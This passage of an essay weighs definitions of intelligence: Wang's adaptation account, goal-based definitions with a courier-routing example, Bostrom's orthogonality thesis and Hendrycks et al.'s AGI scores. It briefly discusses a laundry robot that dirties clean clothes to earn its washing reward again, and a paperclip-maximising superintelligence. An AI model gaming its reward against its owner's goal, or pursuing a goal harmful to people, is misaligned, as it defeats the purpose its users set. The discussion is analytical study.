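Wang defines intelligence as an information-processing system's ability to adapt to its surroundings when it has "insufficient knowledge and resources". Such a system has limited speed and memory, and new tasks on any subject can arrive at any moment with a time limit. *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation* (2020) argues that this is the normal condition of anything that acts in the physical world, where no two situations are exactly the same.

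For Wang, a system adapts when it tries to use past experience to deal with the future. Its adjustments may still be adaptive if the future turns out to be unlike the past and they make things worse. A goal-based definition is largely consistent with this, as long as actions are judged by the information available at the time.

The main disagreement is about systems that succeed without adapting. Suppose two programs plan a courier's routes from the same map and the same daily list of closures. One uses a fixed method that its designers worked out in advance, and 95 per cent of its parcels arrive on time. The other started with no method and has reached 80 per cent by trial and error. Under a goal-based definition, the fixed program is more intelligent at this job, but Wang doesn't consider it intelligent at all. He calls this kind of fixed ability computation in machines and instinct in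 animals, and he accepts that it often works better when the environment is stable.

Now suppose that the list of closures becomes unreliable. The fixed program goes on trusting it and falls to 60 per cent, while the learning program adjusts and stays at 80. If this lasts for *m* months of the year, the fixed program still does better over the whole year when

95 × (12 − *m*) + 60 × *m* > 80 × 12,

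which is true when *m* is below about 5.1. Beyond that, the goal-based definition also favours the learning program. The two definitions therefore rank the programs alike when conditions change enough, and disagree in a stable town.

On Carnap's tests, Wang's definition matches the common feeling that ordinary software is too rigid to be intelligent, and it has been fruitful for Wang, who designed a reasoning system around it. In a survey that Chen cites, 56 per cent of respondents agreed with it, more than with any of the eight other definitions. But it is hard to use for comparisons, because it gives no clear way to measure how well a system adapts separately from how well it performs. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, which would also fit better with how people talk about animals and human experts.

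Wang in turn objects that Legg and Hutter ignore the time and computation that thinking takes. Their ideal agent, AIXI, has unlimited computing power and in effect examines every possibility, which few people would call an intelligent way to solve a problem. This is a good objection to their formula, but a goal-based definition can include time limits in the environment, and then a system that tries everything will usually finish too late.

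### Foolish goals

Some people think that pursuing a foolish goal efficiently isn't intelligent. A fraudster, for example, may plan perfectly but still be wasting their life. Robert Sternberg, who once defined intelligence as skill in achieving whatever you want, has moved towards this view. In *Adaptive Intelligence* (2021), he argues that intelligence should help people adapt to the world and improve it, and that high test scores have done little to stop humanity from damaging the environment it depends on.

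In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. He argues that almost any level of this skill could be combined with almost any final goal, so a machine far more intelligent than people might have making paperclips as its only final goal. One exception is that a very simple mind couldn't hold a very complicated goal.

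Part of this dispute is about words. Defining intelligence as skill in choosing means leaves the ends open, while a definition that requires good ends excludes the paperclip machine. But refusing to call the machine intelligent wouldn't make it any worse at acquiring materials. Bostrom's claim that such a machine is possible would still stand, and we would need another word for the skill that made it dangerous.

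Many foolish goals are poor means to a more important goal. A courier who wants above all to get home alive, but jumps red lights to save two minutes, has chosen a bad subgoal. A goal-based definition counts this as a failure because jumping the lights makes the more important goal less likely to be achieved. Chen's example of a laundry robot is different. Its designers reward it for washing dirty clothes, so it dirties clean ones to wash them again. Chen takes this as a case where pursuing a reward doesn't match what people call intelligence. But the robot does well by its own reward and badly by its owner's goal of having clean clothes, so whether it acts intelligently depends on which goal is the standard.

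Requiring good goals also makes the definition less exact, because people disagree about which goals are good. It makes the definition less fruitful too, because one can investigate whether better planners tend to choose better goals only by assessing the planning and the goals separately. Everyday language already separates them to some extent, since people can call a poisoner intelligent but would hardly call one wise.

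### One ability or several?

Carnap concluded that people arguing about probability were using one word for two things. Some meant how strongly evidence supports a claim, and others meant how often something happens in the long run. No single concept could replace both. Pluralists think something similar is true of intelligence.

Wang holds a version of this view. Researchers have tried to make machines resemble people in their brain structure, their behaviour, the problems they can solve, their separate mental functions or their general principles of reasoning. Wang doubts the common assumption that these approaches will eventually fit together, because each calls for different design choices, and progress towards one may bring no progress towards another. Aeon's *Why intelligence exists only in the eye of the beholder* goes further and compares intelligence to beauty, as a quick way for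 humans to notice what they value in one another. That may explain why people admire some abilities more than others, but whether someone has an ability, such as a courier's ability to find the open bridge, doesn't depend on who is watching.

AI gives pluralists their best evidence, because its abilities can be much more uneven than a person's. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult's mental abilities. They divide these abilities into ten areas, based on a leading theory of human abilities, with each area worth up to 10 points. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. The mathematics score rose from 4 to 10, but both models scored 0 in storing new long-term memories.

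A total can hide such gaps. Suppose one system scores 5 in all ten areas, and another scores 10 in five areas and 0 in the rest, so both have 50 points. The second is better at any job that needs only its strong areas, but it may be useless at a job that needs all ten, which the first might do poorly. Multiplying the scores instead of adding them would give the second system a total score of 0, however high its other scores were. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even a system with 90 points would be severely handicapped if it couldn't form new memories.

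The profile can also mislead. A model that stores no memories can still keep notes in a file and read them the next day. The notes make it more competent and may be all that a particular job requires. Newer models may have filled some of the gaps the study found.

Under a goal-based definition, intelligence doesn't have to be a single ability. It can include any abilities that enable actions that contribute to a stated goal, and different goals can require different abilities. Without a stated goal and set of situations, the question of which of two systems is more intelligent therefore often has no definite answer. This is easy to overlook when comparing people, because their abilities tend to be correlated (the general factor), so someone who reasons better probably also remembers more. For a model that scores 10 for mathematics and 0 for storing memories, the comparison clearly depends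 on the job.
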